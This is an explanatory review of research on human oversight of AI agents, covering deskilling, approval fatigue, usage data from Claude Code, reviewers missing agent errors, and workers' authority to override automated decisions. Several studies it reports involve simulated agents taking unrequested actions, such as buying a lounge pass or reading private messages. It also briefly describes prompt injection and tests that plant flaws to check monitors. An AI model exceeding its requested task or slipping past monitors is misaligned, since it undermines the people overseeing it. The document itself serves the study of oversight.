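A recruiter who has lost track of the current applicants can catch up by reading their files. Skill takes longer to rebuild. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gives operators less practice, even though they need more skill than usual when they take over from a failing system. She also noted that the operators of early automated plants had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

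*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. However, worry is weak evidence of actual skill loss, and direct measurements are scarce.

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and a randomised trial then determined which days it was switched on.

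The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool. The share of procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

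*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of evidence on AI and human judgement, summarises the published objections. The patients differed before and after, nobody recorded how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope (when they do much of the looking), and there were only 19 doctors. Adenomas found per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas did not change. Doctors who had become much less skilled might be expected to miss some advanced growths too, although these were so rare that a modest decline could easily have gone undetected.

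A heavier workload or a different mix of patients is another possible explanation. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas, and patients from a waiting list might have fewer to find. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. That difference was not significant after adjustment, but it would be expected if something other than the AI had lowered detection both with and without it.

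The study also covered too short a period for lasting skill loss to be the most likely explanation. Budzyń and colleagues rule out an unrelated drift over time by arguing that experienced doctors' skills would not normally change much within a few months. The same argument counts against the doctors having forgotten how to find adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when it is off. That would still harm patients, but an employer might be able to reverse it more easily than a loss of skill.

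Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, similarly warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. Other colonoscopy research contrasts with the Polish study's findings. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls their results a reassuring signal. On balance, the Polish study is a good reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but it does not reliably estimate how much AI reduces it.

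### People who are still learning

Experiments can separate the effect of AI from changes in patients or workload, but they mostly test short tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked on fraction problems, and some had an AI assistant for the first 12. They solved more problems than the control group and gave up less often while they had the assistant, but solved fewer and skipped more after the researchers removed it. Part of this gap could have come from the screening, which people who couldn't do fractions might have passed by submitting the AI's answers, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

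*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles with a simulated assistant. People asked for help more often when it cost less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. The researchers controlled the cost of help but not who asked for it, so those who asked may have done worse partly because weaker solvers asked more often.

There is also some evidence from professional skills. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to AI understood concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. The effect was strongest among those who used the AI passively, and they did not save significant time. Developers need to read and debug code to review an agent's work, so this result is more directly relevant to oversight than the puzzle results are.

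These learners had no established skill to lose. An employer can have both problems if its senior recruiters lose skill through lack of practice and its junior ones never learn to judge an application by themselves. The second problem takes longer to notice because senior recruiters can make up for it until they leave.

How people use the system seems to matter as much as whether they use it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes AI use that replaces a learner's thinking from use that supports it, and reports that giving people feedback on how they used an assistant led them to hand over less of the work. This fits the passive use in the software study. It also implies that an agent that completes a whole job leaves fewer chances for supportive use than an assistant that answers questions. None of these studies compared the two, and the Polish doctors used AI that only pointed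 things out, so the studies cannot show that skill falls faster as autonomy rises.

Some lost skills may not be worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications with the newer methods. Similarly, calculators have made long division unnecessary for most people.

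Chehade's example holds only once the technology can handle its own failures. Until then, someone still needs the old skill, and anyone overseeing the system needs enough of it to recognise a mistake. A recruiter can safely forget how to sort CVs alphabetically, but still needs to be able to tell a strong application from a weak one in order to check the tool.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

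Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, combine lost awareness and lost skill into an argument about oversight itself. Their August 2026 paper takes the position that "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can take wrong actions that are costly or irreversible. Developers cannot test every possible sequence of actions in advance, so people must supervise agents while they work.
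2. Supervising well requires knowledge of the task, situation awareness and critical judgement.
3. Current agents make it hard to use these abilities. The user has a job to finish as well as an agent to supervise, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them.
4. Long use of automated systems also weakens the abilities themselves, because people get less practice and come to rely on shortcuts.
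5. People who oversee agents therefore become less able to do so over time, unless developers and employers take steps to prevent it.

It is hard to dispute that agents need supervision when they can make payments or delete files, though the need is weaker when software limits them to actions that someone can undo. There is also decent evidence that people struggle to follow an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Repeated requests for permission can make this worse by tiring the user.

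The argument depends most on its fourth step, which has the least support. Mitchell and colleagues base it on the older work on automation, developers' own accounts of losing focus, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A difference in brain activity during essay writing does not show that people have become worse at catching an agent's mistakes. A convincing test would follow people who oversee agents for months and compare their error detection with that of similar people who do the same work by hand.

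Most of this evidence also concerns people who let a system do their work rather than oversee it. A recruiter still practises by carefully reading 20 rejected files a day and forming an independent view of each, but not by clicking "approve" 80 times. It therefore seems too broad to say that automation erodes skill, and passive oversight is the more likely cause of any decline. But as a system's autonomy increases, active oversight takes up more of the time the system was supposed to save, so many employers may end up with passive oversight.

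Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could also affect the agents. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened.

### Three replies to the argument

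Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that these effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that people using a search engine evaluate results, whereas people using an agent authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The tasks do differ, but that doesn't show that adaptation will fail. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that a large body of evidence from earlier technologies points against skill loss, while the evidence for AI consists of one contested study and some small or correlational ones. People may well adapt to a given agent and then have to start again when their employer replaces it.

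Others think better tools will solve the problem by giving users clearer explanations and fuller records of what an agent did. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they argue that an explanation helps only someone with the attention and knowledge to assess it, and that no display can compensate for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the job. The air traffic experiment gives some support to the case for better tools, because a good display greatly reduced the harm from a first failure. However, those controllers all had relevant experience, so the result doesn't show that a display can make up for missing skill.

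A third view is that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning AI, or making it pursue what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on future advances, while laws and safety policies require oversight today. They add that no agent will suit everyone because different users want conflicting things. Their point about current requirements is stronger. If agents do become much more reliable, the break-even formula implies that employers should give them more autonomy, and a worse human response to rare failures might then be acceptable.

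### Rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers take deliberate steps to protect workers' skills. Workers would regularly do the task without AI, and rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Several people would share long or high-stakes oversight so that each could rest. A reviewer who missed planted errors would get a break, a different task or more training.

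For the recruiter, this could mean filling one post in ten without the screening tool. Reading 100 applications for that post at three minutes each would take five hours, and overall the employer would lose a tenth of the reading time the tool saves. The recruiter would get practice, and the employer could compare the recruiter's unaided decisions with the tool's recommendations.

Mitchell and colleagues draw these proposals from earlier research but do not test them on people who oversee agents. The Polish colonoscopy study gives a reason for caution, because its doctors were in effect already rotating. After the AI arrived, they did nearly half of the colonoscopies in the analysis (648 of 1,382) without it, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. If the AI caused that drop, frequent unassisted work did not prevent it. An employer that introduces rotation should therefore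 measure how well its recruiters judge applications unaided, before the tool arrives and at intervals afterwards.

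## Approving each step or monitoring an agent

An employer that uses an agent has to decide when the agent should stop for human input. The employer can require approval for every action, require it only for risky actions, or let the agent run while someone monitors it and can interrupt.

Suppose the recruiter's screening tool is an agent that takes 360 actions to open 100 applications, save a score for each, and draft and send 80 rejections.

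| Arrangement | What the recruiter has to do | What happens if attention lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | Answer 360 requests, mostly about harmless steps | The agent waits, unless the recruiter clicks "approve" without reading |
| Approve risky actions only | Answer the requests that the software flags | Flagged actions wait, but harmful actions that the software missed go ahead |
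| Monitor and interrupt | Follow the work, notice a problem unprompted and stop it in time | The agent carries on |

The recruiter needs an hour to answer the 360 requests at ten seconds each, and 280 of them concern steps that don't reach an applicant. Monitoring removes the requests, but the recruiter then has to work out when to check on the agent as well as what to decide.

When a person approves only the actions that software flags as risky, the share of harmful actions stopped is *r* × *h*, where *r* is the share the software flags and *h* is the share of those that the person stops. For example, if the software flags four of the five wrongful rejections and the recruiter stops three of those four, they have stopped 60%. A recruiter who checked all 80 and caught three of the five would stop just as many but spend more time. Flagging catches more mistakes only if people check the flagged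 cases better than they would have checked everything.

Coding agents already offer versions of all three arrangements. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval before every command and file change by default, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) checks each action for potentially destructive effects. The programmer Simon Willison considers this better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content the agent reads.

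### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less attention as they pile up. Each request interrupts the worker, and most are harmless. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a short script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Such reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

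Most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The recruiter would see something like "Send email to applicant 57?", without the application or the reason for the rejection. Some products reduce the number of prompts by asking the user to approve a plan instead of each step. But a recruiter who approves a plan to reject everyone below a certain score has not seen any of the five applicants whose scores are wrong.

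A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, puts the approval rate for agents' permission prompts at 93%. If a hiring tool proposed 80 rejections and 75 were correct, a recruiter who made no mistakes would have an approval rate of 94%.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Respondents who reviewed code carefully did this almost as often as the others (61% against 67%, not a significant difference). Reviewing code carefully offers limited protection, since a command can delete data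 or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny. Wu and colleagues found this in 48 of 77 comparisons between autonomy in a kind of work and approval of a type of action. These developers did not make up for it with other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more actions.

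The survey did not vary autonomy, so a relaxed attitude could explain both the extra autonomy and the quick approvals. It also did not record whether the approved actions were harmful, and approving a harmless action quickly is sensible. The survey does not show that attention falls as requests accumulate, which is what "fatigue" implies. Wu and colleagues support that claim by citing earlier research in which people were less attentive to repeated warnings.

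### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest record of how people supervise an agent, drawing on millions of interactions. It reports two changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. They use full automatic approval more often, in roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions and over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupt the agent more often, in 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions and around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it stops.

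The agent also stopped to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

These stops shift some of the work of noticing problems from the user to the agent. They help only if the agent recognises when it needs help, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (Enoiu, 2026) calls the assumption that an agent will ask for human help when it needs it "escalation overreliance". The paper offers no data on how common this is, but a person who has seen an agent ask many sensible questions could easily take its silence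 to mean that all is well.

Anthropic found less human involvement in harder work done through its API, the service that other companies use to build their own agents. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the records sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

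### More selective, or less careful?

Anthropic interprets the Claude Code figures as a change of strategy. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have learned which actions are safe and save their attention for the rest. Ma and colleagues found that experts scrutinised an agent's output more than novices did, which partly fits this reading. But those participants were experts in the work itself, and someone can complete 750 sessions with an agent without gaining that expertise.

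Experienced users may instead have become complacent, turning on automatic approval because nothing terrible has happened so far and interrupting only when a problem is obvious. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they had already received enough help.

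Other explanations also fit the figures. Claude Code requires approval by default, so automatic approval may rise partly because people discover the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay. The two averages could also describe different people, with some users approving everything automatically while others do most of the interrupting.

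Knowing how many errors users missed would help decide between the two readings. Suppose, for illustration, that 32% of interruptions correct a real error, whatever the user's experience. In 1,000 turns, new users interrupt 50 times and correct 16 errors, while experienced users interrupt 90 times and correct about 29. If the agent makes 32 errors with each group, new users correct 50% of them and experienced users correct about 91%. But if experienced users set harder tasks and the agent makes 116 errors, they correct only 25%. The interruption rates are the same in both scenarios, and Anthropic did not measure the number of errors.

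A change in the number of human interventions is hard to interpret because it isn't good or bad in itself. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents that fall as progress, and the rise in interruptions among its customers as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be correct.

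Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The evidence on approvals partly supports this view, but the usage data can't show that monitoring is safer. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The company also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so monitoring may work less well in fields such as hiring.

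### What developers look at

People will not necessarily monitor an agent just because it stops asking for approval. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at work, 12 of them at the researchers' company. The developers set limits before a task, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely monitored the agent as it worked, and most never actively looked at its reasoning.

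By contrast, 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The two findings may reflect different kinds of work, since the interviewed developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Watching the output can also mean anything from following each step to glancing at the screen.

When the interviewed developers reviewed finished work, they used four shortcuts:

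- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed files and summaries for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they lacked the knowledge to judge its work.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some seem much safer than others. Relying on tests at least means the code gets run, though the developers recognised that this shortcut was only as good as the tests. Reviewing a plan cannot show whether the agent carried out a step badly. Trusting the agent with unfamiliar work is the riskiest shortcut, because people check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer released a feature in a programming language learned only a month earlier, after reviewing every line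 and finding that they "looked legit".

Supervision is also tiring, even for people who benefit from agents. Half of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An employer that counts only the hours an agent saves would miss this effort.

### Mistakes that reviewers missed

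A few small experiments can show how many errors people overlook, which surveys and usage logs can't. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lets users edit its plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

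In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three participants noticed. Requiring approval for risky actions would not have prevented this error, because estimating a price doesn't look risky. Nor would it prevent a screening tool from misreading an applicant's experience, which does no harm until a rejection based on it goes out.

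The second study tested three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the comparison is rough. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable, much as the developers tended to trust the plan.

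The third study compared the original display with a new one that combined the list of requirements and assumptions with a detailed record of the agent's work. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one. But the reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the original. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the original (3.6).

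The study had too few participants to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy. Still, they missed nearly half of the mistakes, even with about five minutes per answer and no other task. Someone who monitors an agent alongside other work might well do worse. Misplaced confidence also rose, which is a reason not to choose a display by how sure its users feel.

### Experiments that changed the agent's autonomy

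Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues varied what people saw. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead varied how much the agent could do alone. They randomly assigned 450 people in the US to agents that spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either a work meeting or a discussion of a family trip. One agent needed approval for every message, another needed it only for messages that a detector flagged as sensitive, and a third sent every message without approval. The researchers also varied how much personal information the agent could use.

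Afterwards, 68% of people whose agent asked only about flagged messages correctly identified whether it had leaked private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. This suggests that fewer, better-chosen requests may hold people's attention. However, with about 150 people per group, the six-point gap between the first two groups could easily be due to chance. The measure also does not show whether people prevented leaks, and those who could only watch had no way to stop a leak even if they noticed it.

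People who approved only flagged messages felt more in control than those who approved everything, although they had less direct control. They also reported more trust and less concern about privacy. Feeling more in control is not evidence of safety, because the detector caught only about 84% of the sensitive messages. If people stopped 60% of leaks when they approved every message, they would have to stop about 72% of the flagged leaks to do equally well with this detector.

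In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of errands and travel, and measured which actions they let through. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the user. The third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private data), choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

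| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds, including writing the rules |

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each request, compared with 8 for people who had to approve everything, yet they blocked no more of the unrequested actions. Screening saved effort without improving the checking, but the session lasted only about 11 minutes. Approval fatigue may have had little time to develop, so the experiment can't show what would happen over a working week.

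The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, people had approved 133, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15. This group's result is less secure than the comparison between the other two, because Yan later recruited extra participants for it alone. Some approvals may have been reasonable. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the task had not requested but many travellers would welcome.

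In one study, 54 researchers used a system of agents that proposed research ideas, wrote them up and evaluated them. The researchers had low, medium or intensive control over the system. The support they felt for their creativity did not rise steadily with control, and their effort shifted from having ideas to verifying them. These findings describe how the researchers experienced the work and do not show how many weak ideas they missed.

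None of these experiments tested the third arrangement, monitoring with the power to interrupt, against the other two. Participants could not interrupt Zhang and colleagues' fully autonomous agent, and Yan's participants responded to requests. The case for monitoring therefore still depends mostly on usage data and the weaknesses of approving each step.

### Testing whether approvals mean anything

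An employer can't find out whether reviewers check work properly from approval counts or from their own accounts. People may be willing to accept unchecked work even when a system has mandatory checkpoints. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a literature-review system with such checkpoints, and 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in its summaries without additional checking.

Approval times are easy to collect and can reveal the worst cases of careless review, such as a recruiter who approves all 80 rejections in four seconds each. Long times are weaker evidence of careful review, because the recruiter may have left the request open during lunch. Patterns in one person's times are more useful, such as approvals that speed up through the afternoon or take equally long for simple and difficult cases.

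Like acceptance rates, edit and rejection rates don't show whether reviewers disagree when they should. An employer that sets a target for disagreement could therefore get more rejections without better checking.

Planting errors, as Hsu and colleagues suggest, directly tests whether a recruiter detects them. In hiring, the errors could be proposals to reject invented applicants who clearly deserve an interview. The employer should also count how often the recruiter refuses correct proposals, because someone who refuses half of all proposals will catch about half of the planted errors without reading any files.

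The test also needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If a recruiter catches five out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. Few recruiters will see 100 planted errors in a month, and planting too many could make them more alert than usual, so it makes sense to spread the test over a longer period or pool the results of several recruiters. The errors should also resemble the tool's real ones, because a recruiter who spots an absurd rejection may still miss an estimate as plausible as the aquarium's ticket price.

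The same test works for monitoring, where there are no approvals to measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes placing deliberate flaws throughout agents' activity and counting those that neither automated monitors nor people catch. It also proposes timing each stage of the response, from the agent's action to the automated flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to repair. According to the paper, nobody has published such a test of the human reviewers who work behind these companies' automated monitors.

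When an action is hard to undo, how soon someone notices an error matters as much as whether they notice it. If a recruiter notices a wrongful rejection an hour after the email went out, the applicant has already read it. To measure this, an employer could randomly assign recruiters to the three arrangements, plant the same errors in each, and count how many would have reached an applicant before anyone stopped them.

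## Overriding a system: authority, ability and willingness

A recruiter who notices a wrongful rejection still has to override the tool to undo it, and that takes authority, ability and willingness. Authority means that the employer allows the override. Ability means that the recruiter can tell when to override and has the means to do it. Willingness means that the recruiter accepts the negative consequences they will face for disagreeing.

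A person can lack any one of authority, ability and willingness while having the other two. Suppose a hiring tool rejects a strong applicant over a two-year career gap, which the application explains as parental leave. A recruiter who has read the explanation and wants to reinstate the applicant lacks authority if company policy reserves that decision for a regional manager. A recruiter who is authorized and willing to reinstate the applicant lacks ability if the screen shows a score of 31 out of 100 but not the application, or if the software has no way to reinstate anyone. A recruiter with both authority and ability may still be unwilling to reverse the rejection, because that means writing a page of justification and taking the blame if the new hire leaves within a month.

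### When workers get the right to overrule

An employer could let new staff overrule the software from their first day, or make them follow it until they know the job. Frank Ma of the University of Auckland, with Stijn Masschelein and Vincent Chong in Western Australia, studied when to grant this authority in an experiment with 161 people. According to Human Resources Director's *AI made better with a human touch*, participants solved problems by using an AI tool's output or overriding it with their own intuition.

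The University of Auckland's announcement *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) reports that people who could override an AI tool early were more motivated and better able to understand complex tasks. Delaying that authority reduced motivation, and combining early authority with incentive pay sped up learning. The announcement is based on the paper *Incentive Contracts and the Timing to Introduce Flexibility on Employee Learning*, which won a 2024 award from AFAANZ, the accounting and finance association for Australia and New Zealand.

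The announcement gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much an employer would gain. The cause is also uncertain. Ma notes that people given authority early get more opportunities to override, so they may have learned more through practice as well as motivation. In hiring, novices would practise on real applicants, but an employer could limit the harm by having a senior colleague review a new recruiter's overrides before they take effect.

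*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives a theoretical reason why authority might affect effort. In its model, an employer gives the final decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI's choices match the employer's interests more closely, but the employer may also need the person to put effort into finding the best option. An employer that needs this effort is more likely to give the person authority and to invest less in making the AI reliable. The intuition is that a recruiter who expects the tool's decision to be final has little reason to review a file carefully.

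Some workers have to answer for decisions they have no authority to change. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers in health care, finance and management about the AI systems they used. In finance, automated systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff explained the result to the customer. Two branch managers described applicants whose bankruptcies had followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. The managers thought the system had missed this context, but they had few ways to record an exception or change the outcome.

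Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which workers remain accountable for outcomes that the system decides. They also point out that the person who uses a system may not be the one who chose how autonomous it is. A bank clerk who thinks the software should recommend refusals rather than issue them can't switch it to that setting. Training the clerk to spot bad refusals would do little good, because the clerk would still lack authority.

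### Adjusting the tool instead of overruling it

Employers can also give workers some control over how the system reaches its recommendations. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts. In *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026) reported that even a small amount of control made people view the algorithm more favourably.

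Zysk and colleagues tested control features in hiring. They asked 181 people to act as a team lead and rate how well three fictional applicants fitted a job. Participants rated each applicant, saw a recommendation and then gave a final rating. The researchers measured the weight on advice, or how far people moved towards the recommendation. They compared a basic version of the system with three others:

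| What participants were told | People | Average weight on advice | *p*-value against the basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI made the recommendation (basic version) | 46 | 0.06 | – |
| They could set the AI's priorities, such as work experience | 44 | 0.30 | 0.023 |
| A colleague had used the AI to make the recommendation | 47 | 0.25 | 0.068 |
| An experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendation | 44 | 0.33 | 0.011 |

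Zysk and colleagues made four comparisons, so they required a *p*-value below 0.0125, and only verification by a colleague met that threshold. But setting priorities raised the weight on advice by almost as much (0.24, compared with 0.27 for verification), so the experiment does not show that verification works better. The result for verification is also fragile because its *p*-value is so close to the threshold that a few participants could change the outcome, and the published test statistics imply 187 participants, six more than the paper describes.

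The priorities people set had no effect on the recommendations, which the researchers had scripted in advance. No colleague had verified anything either. If these features do increase reliance, the appearance of control may be enough to cause it, and could increase reliance on a bad tool as much as on a good one. An employer that adds adjustable settings may therefore get fewer overrides without better decisions.

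### Experts who could see the error

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct a score that was plainly wrong. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with a score of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the score to a colleague or an AI grader, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved 2. A list marked each answer correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair score with simple arithmetic.

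Teachers then gave their own grade. The table shows the average gap between that grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the score at 5 had a gap of 3.

| Error in the score | Gap if a colleague gave it | Gap if the AI gave it | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5, not 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5, not 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

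Goulas and colleagues' main finding is that the AI label widened the gap for harsh scores by 22% after adjustment for teachers' characteristics. Without adjustment, the gap widened by 0.20 points, or about 14%. The label made no significant difference for lenient scores.

The label's effect is modest compared with the teachers' general failure to correct the scores. Even when the harsh score was labelled as a colleague's, teachers on average left nearly half of the original three-point error uncorrected. For lenient scores, they left almost two-thirds. The harsh version is closer to the recruiter's problem, because a wrongful rejection also starts with a score that is too low.

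The teachers had the authority to enter any grade and the information to work out the right one, so the experiment is better evidence of deference than of missing knowledge. Having the evidence on the screen evidently didn't ensure that they used it to form their own judgement. However, the teachers had little at stake, since the only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey. Real grading is also more ambiguous and hurried, which Goulas and colleagues think could either increase reliance on AI or prompt more independent judgement.

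The paper's explanation for the effect is less convincing. It attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as able and responsible, but on average the teachers rated the AI's ability below a human grader's, even for harsh scores. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they are a reason not to assume that a company's most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

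Feedback on results does not necessarily solve the problem. The health news site DHInsights describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which physicians treated fictitious patients. An AI system had wrongly classified the patients as having high or low sensitivity to the treatment, and the physicians did not learn this from the feedback, although they could have. In the second experiment, they also failed to notice that patients healed just as often without the treatment. The physicians did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. Recruiters get even less feedback, because they seldom find out about wrongful rejections.

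### What disagreeing costs

A recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' interviews said that once the AI's recommendation appears, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." Disagreement can also cause friction with colleagues. A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the system's output disrupted everyone else's work. Both accounts come from a small interview study, but the incentive they describe is easy to recognise. A recruiter who reinstates an applicant is visibly responsible if that person later fails in the job, while a wrongful rejection that the recruiter lets stand will probably never be discovered.

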